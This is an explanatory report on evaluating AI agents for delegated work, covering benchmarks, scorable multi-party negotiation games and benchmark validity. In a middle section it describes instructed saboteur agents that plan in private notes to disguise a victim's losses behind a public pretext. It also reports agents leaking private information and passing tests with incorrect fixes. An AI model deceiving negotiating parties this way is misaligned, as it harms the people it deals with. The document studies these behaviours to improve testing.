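| Personal errands | ShellBench, 100 tasks | A model judge or a program checks every criterion, and one failure fails the task | 66.4% (GPT-6.2 Astra at its highest effort setting, December 2026) | How much harm a failed check would do |

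For customer service, τ²-bench is now a better choice than its predecessor, τ-bench. A buyer should look for a recent score on its 279 tasks or run the benchmark.

The percentages in different rows are not comparable. An agent with an independent 95% chance of meeting each of eight criteria would pass only about 66% of tasks under ShellBench's rule (0.95^8 ≈ 0.66), but would score 95% under Epoch's partial credit.

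The reasons agents fail also matter. In one ShellBench task, the agent has to recommend a restaurant that everyone can reach and afford, and name the files that support the choice. One listing shows a bistro as open, but an email reveals a private party there that evening. Agents chose the right restaurant in 828 of 846 attempts but passed only 220, and 518 attempts failed solely because the answer didn't name the required files. That matters if the user wants to check the reasoning. More worryingly, among all attempts that met every criterion for correctness, 11.2% broke a safety criterion, such as keeping private information out of a reply.

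Models rank differently on different kinds of work. When Koc and colleagues averaged ShellBench scores over harnesses and effort settings, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 were within a point of each other. But on the Remote Labor Index, Fable 5.2 scored about twice GPT-6 Astra's 21%, according to Anthropic's November figures. GPT-6.2 Astra did much worse than Fable 5.2 on Epoch's tasks, but *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranked it first on a set of 206 tasks in 11 fields, including chip design, finance and law.

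The harness can matter as much as the model. Across 18 models, Koc and colleagues found that the choice of model typically changed the pass rate by 47.9 points and the choice of harness by 8.3. Among the five best models, the choice of model changed it by 7.9 points and the choice of harness by 9.6. GPT-6 Astra passed 65.3% of attempts in a harness called Pi and 55.4% in Claude Code.

Test scores go out of date quickly. The best agent on the Remote Labor Index scored 2.5% in October 2025, so a decision to rule out agents for freelance work based on that score is worth revisiting.

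### When an existing test will do

*Work Agents*, a survey by Xu, Du and colleagues (2026), sorts delegated work by whether the work ends when the agent delivers its result, and by how much the agent must find out before and while it acts. Both distinctions are useful for matching a task to a test. For example, recommending a restaurant is a poor test for arranging a contract that binds someone for a year.

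An existing test will do if it meets all of these conditions:

- The agent has to find out the same kinds of fact, from similar sources.
- The same kinds of party take part, with similar reasons to withhold information or mislead.
- The work ends at the same point.
- The grading would catch the mistake that would do the most damage, and the test has enough cases to show how often it happens.
- The score is recent and comes from the same model in the same harness.

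This assumes that the test is sound. Its answers may be wrong or have leaked into training data, and graders may disagree. If the test fails any of the conditions and a mistake would be serious, the organisation needs a new one. If mistakes would be minor and easy to reverse, it may be enough to use a test that nearly matches the task and monitor the first few hundred cases closely. Rejecting an agent takes less evidence than accepting one. A poor recent score on an easier version of the task is usually enough to reject it.

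τ²-bench includes a customer, a policy and a database, as in the coffee machine dispute, but no seller with $240 at stake and no courier's record to interpret. A marketplace could use its scores to choose a shortlist of agents, then test those on a few hundred of its own old disputes. Existing scores are less useful to the clinic, because although OccuBench includes emergency triage, its roughly 21 healthcare tasks are too few to tell whether an agent misses one urgent message in ten or one in a hundred.

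None of the tests in the table closely matches the supplier contract work, because none has the agent bargain with a counterpart that gains when the agent gives way. A suitable test would need a counterpart with its own secret limits and a way to calculate the best deal the agent could have got.

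## Building a test with a computable score: a six-party negotiation

The food company can't easily test an agent on real supplier contracts, because it may take months to find out whether a deal was good. A scorable game avoids the wait. It is a negotiation exercise in which each party has a secret score sheet that lists its points for every option, so anyone with all the sheets can calculate what a deal is worth to each party.

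Such games began as a teaching aid. *Scorable Games* (Susskind, 1985) described HarborCo, in which six parties negotiate over a new deepwater port and the scoring gives the most credit to a settlement that all six accept. Points let a teacher compare groups that reach very different deals. In a 1982 book, the game theorist Howard Raiffa had already explored many ways to quantify negotiation results, according to the Harvard Program on Negotiation's *The Value of Using Scorable Simulations in Negotiation Training*. When several groups of people play HarborCo, typically only some reach a deal, and very few get all six parties to agree.

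### Six parties and 720 possible deals

Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues adapted HarborCo for language models in *Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (2024), the fuller version of the 2023 paper that proposed negotiation games. They kept the original points and thresholds but wrote their own story around them.

In one telling, a company called Eventix wants to build a coastal sports zone in Aberdeen, with a grant from the Ministry of Culture and Sport. The city's governor and the local Workers' Union like the project but want better terms. The Green Alliance wants to protect the coast, and neighbouring cities fear that they will lose tourists. A separate agent plays each party, and together they must settle five issues:

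| Issue | Options |
|---|---|
| Government grant | £2 billion, £1.5 billion, £1 billion, none |
| Location of buildings | Offshore, mixed, onshore |
| Environment | Some permanent harm, preserve the balance, enhance |
| Compensation to neighbouring cities | £400 million, £300 million, £200 million, £100 million, none |
| Jobs | All reserved for the union, 2:1 in its favour, 1:1, no preference |

A deal takes one option from each row, so there are 4 × 3 × 3 × 5 × 4 = 720 possible deals.

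Each party's best possible deal is worth 100 points to it, but the parties care about different things. Eventix can get up to 35 points from the grant but only 11 from the environment. The Green Alliance can get up to 55 from the environment and the other 45 from the location. The neighbouring cities can get up to 60 from compensation. Because of these differences, a party can trade a concession on something it hardly values for something it wants.

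Most of the preferences follow from the story, but an agent that relied on stereotypes would get a few wrong. For example, the Ministry gets 40 points for granting £1 billion and none for paying nothing, because it secretly wants a say in the project.

### Scores, thresholds and payoffs

Write x for a deal and x_A to x_E for the options it contains. The score of party i is the sum of its points for those options:

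S_i(x) = s_i(x_A) + s_i(x_B) + s_i(x_C) + s_i(x_D) + s_i(x_E)

Each party also has an acceptance threshold, τ_i, below which it prefers no deal. Eventix needs 55 points, the Ministry 65, the neighbouring cities 31, the governor 30, and the Green Alliance and the union 50 each. A deal is feasible if at least five of the six parties reach their thresholds. Eventix and the Ministry must be among them, which gives each a veto. Of the 720 deals, 55 are feasible, and 12 of those meet all six thresholds.

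What a party receives at the end is its utility:

U_i = S_i(x) if the final deal x is feasible, and B_i if it is not

B_i is the party's payoff when the talks fail, known as its BATNA (best alternative to a negotiated agreement). B_i normally equals the threshold, so a party that holds out for too much and gets no deal still receives its minimum. If the other five parties overrule it, a party can receive less than its minimum, because it gets its score for a deal it would have rejected.

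Abdelnabi and colleagues describe a compromising agent as one that looks for the deal with the highest value of

f_i(x) = w_i S_i(x) + Σ w_j S*_j(x)

among the deals that meet its own threshold. The sum runs over all the other parties j. The weights w say how much the agent cares about each party's score, and a compromising agent gives its own score no more weight than anyone else's. The star marks an estimate. The agent can't see the others' score sheets, so it has to infer their points from who they are and what they say.

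The agents receive their aims in ordinary language, such as an instruction to seek a balanced agreement, and the harness never calculates f. The formula is still useful because it separates an agent's aims (the weights) from how well it has assessed the situation (the estimates).

In a smaller example game, a proposer, a funder and some neighbours negotiate over the size of a project (large or small) and the compensation (low or high). All three parties must agree.

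- The proposer gets 60 points for large and 30 for small, plus 40 for low compensation and 10 for high. It needs 60.
- The funder gets 50 for large and 40 for small, plus 50 for low and 20 for high. It needs 55.
- The neighbours get 10 for large and 50 for small, plus 20 for low and 50 for high. They need 55.

| Deal | Proposer | Funder | Neighbours | Feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large, low | 100 | 100 | 30 | No |
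| Large, high | 70 | 70 | 60 | Yes |
| Small, low | 70 | 90 | 70 | Yes |
| Small, high | 40 | 60 | 100 | No |

Two of the four deals are feasible. If the neighbours' threshold rises to 65, only the small project with low compensation remains.

Even with the original threshold, a compromising proposer with equal weights and perfect information would prefer the small project with low compensation, which totals 230 points, to the other feasible deal, the large project with high compensation, which totals 200. (The large project with low compensation also totals 230, but the neighbours would reject it.) But if the proposer assumes that the neighbours care only about money, it might credit them with 100 points for high compensation and none for size. It would then value the large project with high compensation at 240 points and the small one with low compensation at 160, so it would propose the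 large one. In the easy version this proposal still succeeds, since the neighbours get 60 points. In the hard version they need 65, so they reject it and the talks end.

The example also shows that a party without a veto can end up worse off than with no deal. If the proposer and the funder could decide alone, they would choose the large project with low compensation and get 100 points each. The neighbours would get 30 points, 25 fewer than if the talks had failed.

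### How a game runs

Before the Aberdeen game starts, each agent receives the story, its own score sheet and threshold, and the rules. Agents may tell each other their priorities but must not reveal any numbers. Eventix opens by proposing its ideal deal. The agents then take 24 turns over four rounds, with each agent going once per round in a new random order.

On its turn, an agent sees its original instructions, the last six public messages, and the plan it wrote on its previous turn. It first writes private notes, in which it can guess what the others want and add up scores. It then writes a public answer of two or three sentences, backing an earlier deal or proposing a new one. Finally, if it will have another turn, it writes a plan for that turn. The other agents see only the public answer.

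An agent that speaks first in one round and last in the next has ten messages between its turns, the most possible. It then sees only the latest six messages, and its plan is the only part of its earlier thinking that it still has.

After the 24 turns, Eventix makes a final proposal, and a program checks whether it is feasible. *Reproducibility Study of Cooperation, Competition, and Maliciousness* (García, Hájková and colleagues, 2025) points out that the program counts each party as accepting whenever that party's score reaches its threshold. The other five agents therefore don't vote, and can affect the result only by influencing what Eventix proposes. One game takes 26 calls to a model, including the opening and the final proposal.

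Abdelnabi and colleagues reproduce one turn in which GPT-4 played Eventix. In its notes, GPT-4 wrote that the other parties were leaning towards a £1.5 billion grant and full environmental enhancement but were split between offshore and mixed building. It first considered offshore building with £200 million in compensation and a 2:1 union quota, then noted that the Ministry, which has a veto, had proposed mixed building. Switching to mixed building cut its score to 52, below its threshold, so it halved the compensation to make up the difference.

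The published score sheets give the value of each deal to every party, which the agent could not see:

| Party | Threshold | Opening proposal | Deal first considered | Deal proposed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eventix | 55 | 100 | 58 | 57 |
| Ministry | 65 | 19 | 68 | 76 |
| Neighbouring cities | 31 | 0 | 46 | 35 |
| Green Alliance | 50 | 0 | 55 | 77 |
| Governor | 30 | 76 | 66 | 63 |
| Workers' Union | 50 | 45 | 76 | 83 |
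| Average | | 40.0 | 61.5 | 65.2 |

The agent was right about what the Ministry wanted, but it didn't need to make the change, because the Ministry would have accepted the first deal, which was three points above its threshold. The second deal was better for the group on average but worse for the neighbouring cities, which ended up only four points above their threshold. Abdelnabi and colleagues criticise the agent for recovering its points on a single issue instead of exploring further. It could have kept the compensation at £200 million and offered the union a 1:1 quota. That would also have given Eventix 57 points and left every other party at least 16 points above its threshold.

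A reader of the transcript would probably have called this a sensible compromise. The score sheets show exactly how good it was and who lost by it.

### What the early models achieved

Abdelnabi and colleagues' main measure is the share of games that end in a feasible deal. They also report the share that end in a unanimous deal, the share of proposals that fall below the proposing agent's own threshold, and the share of public answers that leak secret scores. A program can calculate all of these except the last, for which they used GPT-4 as a judge.

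With the best instructions, six GPT-4 agents reached a feasible final deal in 81% of games, while six GPT-3.5 agents reached one in 20% at best. Both models are long out of date, so these figures don't measure what agents can do now, but they show how much the test's scores can differ between models.

The result depended heavily on how the agents were told to write their private notes. The full instructions told each agent to calculate its score for each recent proposal, infer what the others prefer, list three acceptable deals, choose one, and plan for the next turn. Abdelnabi and colleagues removed steps to see what each contributed.

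| Steps in GPT-4's instructions | Feasible final deal | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| None | 25% | 0% |
| All five | 15% | 10% |
| All except listing three deals | 45% | 5% |
| All except listing three deals and planning | 28% | 4% |
| Infer preferences, choose a deal, plan | 81% | 33% |
| Choose a deal, plan | 60% | 15% |

Two of the steps, listing acceptable deals and scoring earlier proposals, made GPT-4 worse. It tended to pick whatever gave it the most points and stopped adapting to the other parties. Planning seems to have helped, since removing it lowered the rate from 45% to 28%. Removing the step of inferring preferences lowered the rate from 81% to 60%.

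GPT-3.5 needed more guidance. With all five steps it succeeded in 20% of games, but the rate fell to 9% without the list of deals, and to zero without either planning or inferring preferences. Even with all five steps, 19% of its proposals were below its own threshold. It often matched options to the wrong points, added the points up wrongly or misjudged whether the total was high enough. A single set of instructions would have favoured one model over the other, so a buyer who copies this test should try several sets for each agent.

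Only 1.4% of GPT-4's proposals fell below its own threshold. According to Abdelnabi and colleagues, its notes on these deals mostly contained the correct total. Sometimes GPT-4 added that the deal was slightly too low but that it was willing to compromise. The program records the same error as for GPT-3.5, but better arithmetic would not fix it because the cause is different.

These percentages are less exact than the scores behind them. Abdelnabi and colleagues ran most settings about 20 times, and a success rate of 81% over so few games is compatible with a true rate between about 60% and 92%. The fall from 81% to 60% without inferring preferences could therefore be partly chance. The researchers also chose the best instructions using results from this same game, which tends to overstate how well those instructions work. Most of the runs used a temperature of 0, which makes a model's choice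 of words as predictable as possible. At a temperature of 1, GPT-4's success rate was 68%, and only 6% of games ended in unanimous agreement.

The 81% success rate includes the 33% of games that ended in a unanimous deal. In about 48% of games, the deal left one party worse off than no deal would have. An organisation whose agent might be the overruled party should look at that party's score as well as the success rate.

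The other measures can also change which model looks best. Llama-2 70b, an early open model from Meta, reached a feasible deal in 76% of games, compared with 60% for its successor, Llama-3 70b. But the older model leaked secret scores in 22% of its answers, compared with 2% for the newer one, and proposed deals below its own threshold nearly three times as often. The newer model would probably have been the better choice for a company that must hide its maximum price from suppliers.

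### Simple baselines

Abdelnabi and colleagues provide several baselines. A deal chosen at random has a 7.6% chance of being feasible (55 of the 720 possible deals are). When they told GPT-4 agents to propose random deals, 10% of games succeeded.

A more demanding baseline uses no language model. It starts with a random deal, which the parties change one at a time, with Eventix last. Each party goes through the issues from most to least important to it, switches each to its favourite option, and stops once it reaches its threshold. No party considers what any other wants, yet 37% of the distinct deals this procedure produces are feasible, and 28% are unanimous.

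GPT-3.5 did worse than the blind-adjustment baseline, which is only a few lines of code. GPT-4 reached a feasible deal 81% of the time, far more often than the baseline, but its rate of unanimous deals, 33%, was only slightly higher than the baseline's. A reader who saw only the 81% would not know that blind adjustment does so well.

An agent may also do well just by reading the story carefully. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked each agent, before any discussion, to guess every party's favourite option on every issue. GPT-4 was right 61% of the time and GPT-3.5 42%. García and colleagues later found that a single agent that never hears from the other parties can often do about as well as six agents that talk to each other, which raises doubts about what the game measures.

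### Making the game harder

Leading models eventually answer nearly every question in a fixed benchmark correctly, so it no longer distinguishes between them. The designer of a scorable game can make it harder by changing only the thresholds. When Abdelnabi and colleagues cut the number of feasible deals from 55 to 30, GPT-4's success rate fell from 81% to 65%. With 17 feasible deals, it fell to 30%. The first drop could be due to chance, but the second is much too large for that. GPT-4 still did far better in the hardest version than random deals, which would have succeeded only 2.4% of the time.

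They also varied the number of parties. With three GPT-4 agents, 90% of games ended in a deal that every agent accepted. This fell to 81% with four, 66% with five and 33% with six.

New stories, such as one about building an airport on a small island, are fairly easy to produce. Abdelnabi and colleagues asked a chatbot to invent six parties with some shared and some conflicting interests, five issues, and reasons for each party's preferences. They then corrected inconsistencies by hand, assigned the points, and adjusted the thresholds until about as many deals were feasible as in the original game. They did this by trial and error, and suggest that a more principled method could replace it.

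New stories also make it harder for a model to succeed by remembering an exercise that teachers have used since 1985. Changing only the names in the original game made no clear difference to GPT-4's performance, and it scored 86% on that version.

| Game | Feasible deals (unanimous) | GPT-4: feasible | GPT-4: unanimous | Simple procedure: feasible | Simple procedure: unanimous |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
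| Original | 55 (12) | 81% | 33% | 37% | 28% |
| New game 1 (airport) | 57 (21) | 65% | 10% | 46% | 22% |
| New game 2 | 57 (18) | 70% | 40% | 62% | 20% |
| New game 3 | 57 (34) | 86% | 81% | 79% | 28% |

The number of feasible deals doesn't reliably predict how hard a game is across different stories. In the first two new games, almost every party cares about almost every issue, so two deals that look equally good to one party may have very different levels of support among the others. In the third, the parties care about fewer issues and are easier to satisfy all at once.

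GPT-4's advantage over the simple procedure also varies a great deal between games. In new game 2, it beat the procedure by only eight points on feasible deals, and in new game 1 it reached fewer unanimous deals than the procedure did. The designer of a new game should therefore rerun the baselines, because a 70% score that is impressive in one game may be ordinary in another.

### Weak, greedy and hostile parties

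All the agents so far used the same model and tried to compromise, which isn't how suppliers behave. Abdelnabi and colleagues varied one factor at a time to test what happens when some parties are less capable or less cooperative.

When GPT-3.5 played Eventix and GPT-4 played everyone else, the success rate fell from 81% to 50%. Towards the end of the talks, GPT-3.5 often proposed deals below its own threshold, which fail even if the other parties like them. When GPT-3.5 instead played the governor and the union, the success rate was 62%. A party played by GPT-3.5 could also score lower than the same party played by GPT-4, which is a small-scale version of Vaccaro's concern about unequal access to good agents.

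A greedy agent is instructed to get as many points as possible without wrecking the deal. In the formula, its own weight is much larger than the others'.

| Who is greedy | Feasible final deal | Unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| No one | 81% | 33% |
| The Green Alliance | 57% | 30% |
| The governor and the union | 65% | 15% |
| Eventix | 27% | 9% |
| Everyone | 26% | 11% |

A greedy Eventix did almost as much damage as six greedy parties, because it alone makes the final proposal. When another party was greedy, it sometimes benefited. In some games the others gradually gave in to its demands and accepted worse outcomes for themselves.

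One of these games also showed that the rules are unclear about whether a bonus counts toward a party's threshold. The parties had converged on onshore building and full environmental enhancement, the two things the Green Alliance wants. Eventix then made a final proposal worth 49 points to itself, six below its threshold. It wrote in its notes that it would receive a 10-point bonus if everyone agreed, which would bring it to 59. By the published score sheets, all five other parties would have accepted. But the count of 12 unanimous deals ignores the bonus, so it leaves this deal out. A program applies an ambiguous rule the same way every time, but the result may still be debatable, so it is worth reading a few failed games to find such cases.

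In the hostile version, the Green Alliance gets 150 points if the talks fail, more than any deal could give it. Its instructions suggest isolating one party by pushing for deals that this party will oppose and others might support. A deal counts only if it satisfies all five parties other than the Green Alliance. The ordinary game is less strict because any one of the four parties without a veto may be left out, so some of the fall in success may come from the stricter rule rather than the sabotage.

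When the saboteur chose its own victim, 63% of games still ended in a deal. In one game, the saboteur, playing the Green Alliance, targeted the Workers' Union. It planned in its private notes to play down the union's losses, while publicly presenting its proposal as crucial for the environment. The proposal would have given the union 38 points, 12 below its threshold. The other agents often ignored such offers and kept to what the majority wanted, and some observed in their notes that only the Green Alliance was proposing something so different.

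Naming the union as the target in the saboteur's instructions lowered the success rate from 63% to 58%, a difference too small to mean much. The effect on the union was clearer, because the deals Eventix proposed, including the final one, gave the union a lower average score than in the ordinary game. The attack worked best when the saboteur's demands suited Eventix and the Ministry, since the three then formed a powerful coalition. So an attack can hurt an agent's client even when the talks end in a deal, and a test that counted only agreements would not detect this.

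### Two-party games

Most negotiations that a company would hand to an agent have only two sides. *Evaluating Language Model Agency through Negotiations* (Davidson, Veselovsky and colleagues, 2024) introduces simpler, two-party games, such as a landlord and a tenant agreeing on a lease. The parties negotiate over one or two issues for at most ten rounds. As in the Aberdeen game, each agent has a secret table of points and writes a private note before each public message.

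The games differ in how far the parties' interests conflict. On a distributive issue, such as how to divide a pizza, one side's gain is the other's loss. On a compatible issue, both sides want the same thing, such as extra cheese, and only have to discover it. In an integrative game, the parties rank the issues differently, so both can gain if one gives up some slices in return for a thicker crust.

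In these games, both sides score zero if they fail to agree, so an agent never does worse by accepting a deal than by walking away. The thresholds in the Aberdeen game test whether an agent recognises an offer it should refuse, which these games cannot test.

Davidson and colleagues report the average payoff both over all games and over only those that end in agreement. The two averages can rank agents differently. EPFL, the university where most of the team worked, explains in a summary of the research that an agent can raise its overall average simply by being very agreeable, while a tough one may do better in the deals it makes but lose more of them. When GPT-4 negotiated against itself over a compatible issue, it agreed in only 58% of games but got 99% of the possible payoff when it did. Claude 2 agreed in 75% of games and got 61% of the possible payoff in those.

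They also had different models play each other. Claude 2 reached agreement most often when models played copies of themselves, but GPT-3.5 was the strongest overall against other models, ahead of the more capable GPT-4. These models are as outdated as those in the Aberdeen games, but the difference between the two settings is still a reason to test a purchasing agent against other models as well as copies of itself, since its suppliers may use different ones.

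Finally, each agent has to write down privately which offers it would accept and which it thinks the other side would accept. The program records any contradiction between these notes and the agent's next public offer. GPT-4's offers were consistent with its stated limits 91% of the time, yet it was among the models least likely to reach a deal.

### A game for the supplier contracts

The food company could combine the two designs. Its test needs only two parties, a buyer and a supplier, but should keep the thresholds because refusing a bad deal is part of the job.

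Building the test would begin with listing the issues and a few options for each. Four levels of discount, three delivery windows, four payment periods, three contract lengths, and a yes or no to emergency deliveries make 288 possible deals. Staff then divide 100 points among the issues. The production manager has to take part, or else the supplier will get no points for always finding a van. The buyer's threshold is the score of last year's terms, since the contract renews automatically if the talks fail. A programmer can list all 288 deals with their scores and count how many both sides would accept.

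The company can then vary the supplier's priorities and threshold to create dozens of cases. Some should have no feasible deal, so that the right result is to let the old contract renew. Others should include a supplier that is greedy or tries to get the agent to reveal its limit.

Because the designer knows both score sheets, the test can measure how much of the available gain the agent won, which is more informative than a success rate. If last year's terms are worth 50 points to the company, the best deal the supplier would accept is worth 74, and the agent gets a deal worth 62, it has won half of the available gain. The company can run the letter asking for 3% off through the same cases to see how much of that gain the letter alone would have won.

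## Checking that the test measures what it claims to

Suppose the food company runs its game and the agent wins half of the available gain. The score sheets make that figure exact, but they don't show that the agent achieved it by negotiating. The agent may have used the briefing to guess what the supplier wanted, or a mistake in the sheets may have made good deals easy to find.

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the ability its makers say it measures. Psychologists developed the idea for traits such as personality, which no one can observe directly. Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, describe several kinds of evidence for it. A refund test has content validity if its cases cover everything important in the job, including sellers who are not fully truthful. It has predictive validity if agents that score well go on to handle real refunds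 well. It has convergent validity if its scores correlate with scores on other refund tests, and discriminant validity if they do not correlate with scores on tests of something else, such as spelling.

Many benchmarks come with little evidence that they measure what they claim to. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 papers that introduced benchmarks at leading conferences up to 2024. Only 53.4% of the papers gave any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16% used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty to compare results. The review did not cover benchmarks that companies released without a conference paper.

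### A negotiator that talked to no one

If the six-party game measures negotiation, an agent with no one to negotiate with should do badly at it. García and colleagues tested this by having an agent play as Eventix with no other agents. It received the shared story, Eventix's score sheet and the opening proposal. In one version it reasoned once and made its final proposal, and in another it revised its ideas over six calls to the model.

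The table shows how often GPT-4o Mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, and Qwen 2.5 32B, an open model, each reached a feasible deal. The "short" instructions include the three steps that had worked best for GPT-4 (infer preferences, choose a deal, plan), and the "full" instructions include all five.

| Model and instructions | Six agents | One agent, six calls | One agent, one call |
|---|---|---|---|
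| GPT-4o Mini, short | 80% | 80% | 90% |
| GPT-4o Mini, full | 70% | 30% | Not reported |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, short | 60% | Succeeded | Succeeded |
| Qwen 2.5 32B, full | 100% | 100% | Not reported |

With the short instructions, GPT-4o Mini did at least as well alone as in a group of six. García and colleagues conclude that the game doesn't effectively measure communication or negotiation.

The briefing accounts for much of this. It names the parties, and a party called the Green Alliance is unlikely to want permanent harm to the coast. It also introduces some issues by describing who is upset about them. In one version, the environmental group argues that the project may damage dolphin and sea lion populations, and other cities ask for compensation because they expect to lose tourists. Eventix can propose a moderate sum right away, without hearing from anyone.

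Under the rules, acceptance is automatic and only Eventix makes the final proposal, so no other party can hold out for more, and Eventix can ignore all five of the others.

This also casts doubt on apparent resistance to manipulation. Six GPT-4o Mini agents with the full instructions reached a deal in 90% of games when one of them was a saboteur that chose its own victim, compared with 70% when all of them cooperated. García and colleagues suspect that the saboteur changed little because Eventix was largely ignoring the other agents.

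### How much better a deal could be

García and colleagues also examined the quality of the acceptable deals using Pareto dominance, a standard idea from economics. One deal Pareto-dominates another if at least one party scores higher under it and no party scores lower. The Pareto front is the set of deals that no other deal dominates.

In the small example with a proposer, a funder and some neighbours, the small project with low compensation gives the three parties 70, 90 and 70 points. The large project with high compensation gives them 70, 70 and 60. Small/low dominates large/high because the proposer gets the same either way and the other two do better. An agent that settles for large/high has reached a feasible deal, but the funder and neighbours together get 30 fewer points than they would under small/low.

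The other two deals in that example aren't feasible, so proposing either leaves the parties with their no-deal payoffs of 60, 55 and 55, which small/low also dominates. Small/low is the only deal on the front when deals are judged by what the parties actually receive.

García and colleagues found 77 acceptable deals in the original version of the six-party game. Of these, 62 lie on the Pareto front, meaning that no party can gain from a different deal unless another loses. García and colleagues infer that the agents only have to find an acceptable deal and have no collective reason to look for a better one.

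Across the acceptable deals, the six parties' average score ranges from 51.5 to 69.8 points, so the best deal gives them about 110 more points in total than the worst. A compromising agent should give everyone's points equal weight, so it has good reason to look for the best deal. But the main measure is the share of games with a feasible deal, so the agent gets no credit for doing this.

The figure of 77 also differs from the 55 that Abdelnabi and colleagues published. García and colleagues traced the difference to a bug in the code that counted acceptable deals. They also found that one part of the evaluation required a party's score to exceed its threshold, while the rest accepted a score equal to it.

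| Game | Acceptable deals, as published | Corrected count | On the Pareto front |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 55 | 77 | 62 |
| New game 1 | 57 | 57 | 47 |
| New game 2 | 57 | 66 | 50 |
| New game 3 | 57 | 89 | 34 |

By the corrected count, a random deal succeeds 10.7% of the time in the original game, up from 7.6%. This is closer to the 10% that GPT-4 agents achieved when told to propose random deals. The correction also affects comparisons between games. The designers tried to give every game about the same number of acceptable deals, but the third new game has 89, which may partly explain why GPT-4 did best on it.

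### How far the result goes

García and colleagues ran only ten games per setting. Eight successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate from about 44% to 97%, so the equal scores don't show that talking makes no difference. With the full instructions, GPT-4o Mini succeeded in seven games out of ten in a group and three out of ten alone. If talking had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur about 18% of the time. The Qwen agent playing alone gave the same output every time, so its ten runs provide no more information than one.

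Conversation seems to have helped somewhat with harder goals. Six Qwen agents reached a unanimous deal in 30% of games with the short instructions, and a feasible deal in three games out of ten in the greedy version. The lone agent never did either. García and colleagues report that a lone Qwen agent also did about as well as six in the three newer games, but six agents succeeded in only 10 to 30% of those, so the lone agent had a low success rate to match.

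Both models are small by current standards, and the study doesn't show how much of GPT-4's 81% came from the briefing. A more capable model would probably infer more from the same text, which would make the problem worse. The evidence supports the claim that the game's main measure can't distinguish a good negotiator from a good reader of briefings, which is narrower than the claim García and colleagues make.

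Abdelnabi and colleagues ran their own test without communication, the blind-adjustment procedure, and 37% of the resulting deals were feasible. But each party adjusted the deal using its own secret score sheet, so the deal still reflected everyone's private information. GPT-4 did better than this procedure, which is evidence that reasoning about other parties helps, but not that talking to them does. The lone agent is the more direct check because it knows only its own scores. In the original results, GPT-4 guessed 61% of the parties' favourite options before any discussion, which was already a hint of the problem.

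García and colleagues recommend letting the agents vote, and redesigning the scores so that fewer deals lie on the Pareto front and the parties can improve on an acceptable deal together. They also recommend adjusting the game until an agent that talks to no one can't compete, and using software to separate the private notes from the public answer. The smallest Qwen model failed to finish 60% of its games, partly because it put its answer under a heading instead of between the required markers, a formatting error that has little to do with negotiating.

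The food company can apply most of this with little effort. If every supplier in its game wants quick payment and a long contract, the agent can guess those priorities. The company should draw some suppliers' priorities at random, so that of two box makers that look identical, one cares most about payment and the other about delivery times. It can then rerun each case with a supplier that sends no messages and only accepts or rejects one final offer. If the agent wins 50% of the available gain with a conversation and 46% without, very little of its score comes from negotiating.

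Random priorities make the game less realistic. A real supplier's priorities depend partly on its circumstances, and inferring the priorities from the circumstances is a useful skill. The company could include both kinds of case and report their scores separately.

### Agents that should fail

The lone negotiator is one of several deliberately handicapped agents that test builders can run. The simplest does nothing. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) found that such an agent passes 38% of τ-bench's airline tasks, more than the 35% that GPT-4o passed.

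The airline tasks include requests that the agent should refuse, such as changing a ticket that doesn't allow changes. The correct outcome is an unchanged database, so an agent that returns an empty reply passes. Including such requests is sensible, since a real agent will get plenty of them. The fault is in the grading, which could have required the agent to look up the fare and explain the refusal. Only 6% of the retail tasks have this problem.

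Zhu and colleagues built their Agentic Benchmark Checklist around two conditions. Task validity means that an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability the test is meant to measure. Outcome validity means that the grader reports success if and only if the agent has completed the task. A test that passes an empty reply violates both conditions. When Zhu and colleagues applied the checklist to ten popular benchmarks, they found that seven had problems with task validity, seven had problems with outcome validity, and all ten had shortcomings in how their results were reported.

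The errors raised some scores and lowered others. In OSWorld, which tests how well agents use a computer, 13 of the 46 tasks in the web browser section had stopped working because the websites had changed. This lowered one agent's score in that section by 28 percentage points. The checklist recommends freezing the test environment and proving that each task is possible by writing a program that completes it.

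For the marketplace's refund test, the useless agents might include one that refuses every claim, one that approves every claim, and one that passes every case to staff. Any report should show their scores next to the real agent's.

Another useful handicap is to withhold the key information from a capable agent. The marketplace could rerun its old disputes without the courier's records. If the score falls only from 85% to 84%, the test is poor evidence that the agent can interpret such records, even if the agent often mentions them. The customer's message may usually reveal the answer, or too few cases may depend on the delivery.

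### Wrong answers in the answer key

SWE-bench Verified was for a time the standard test of programming agents. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark has 500 tasks, each based on a real issue in one of 12 open-source Python projects. Automated tests check whether the agent's fix works. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presented it as a more reliable, human-validated selection from an older benchmark.

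In February 2026, OpenAI withdrew its support for SWE-bench Verified in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026). The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models. It audited 27.6% of the tasks, chosen because models often failed them, and found that at least 59.4% of these had faulty tests that rejected working solutions.

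Multiplying the two figures shows that at least 16% of the benchmark's problems have faulty tests. An agent that fixed every problem correctly might therefore have scored only about 84%, not far above the best model's 80.9%. At that level, a higher score could easily mean that a model was better at guessing what the faulty tests required.

A test can also accept wrong answers. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier research in which agents passed 5.2% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified with incorrect fixes. Checking only the tasks that agents fail would miss these errors.

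A common fault is grading on a requirement that the task never mentions. Ding (2026), in *What the Specification Did Not Say*, examined programming tasks whose hidden tests depended on details such as the exact name of a constant. Of 98 tasks in one benchmark, 25 contained a test that required a name or path the agent could neither read nor infer. Parts of the code with such a requirement failed in 80.6% of runs, compared with 48.4% for similar parts without one. But removing the affected tests left the ranking of the agents largely unchanged, so a flawed benchmark may still be good enough for drawing up a shortlist of agents.

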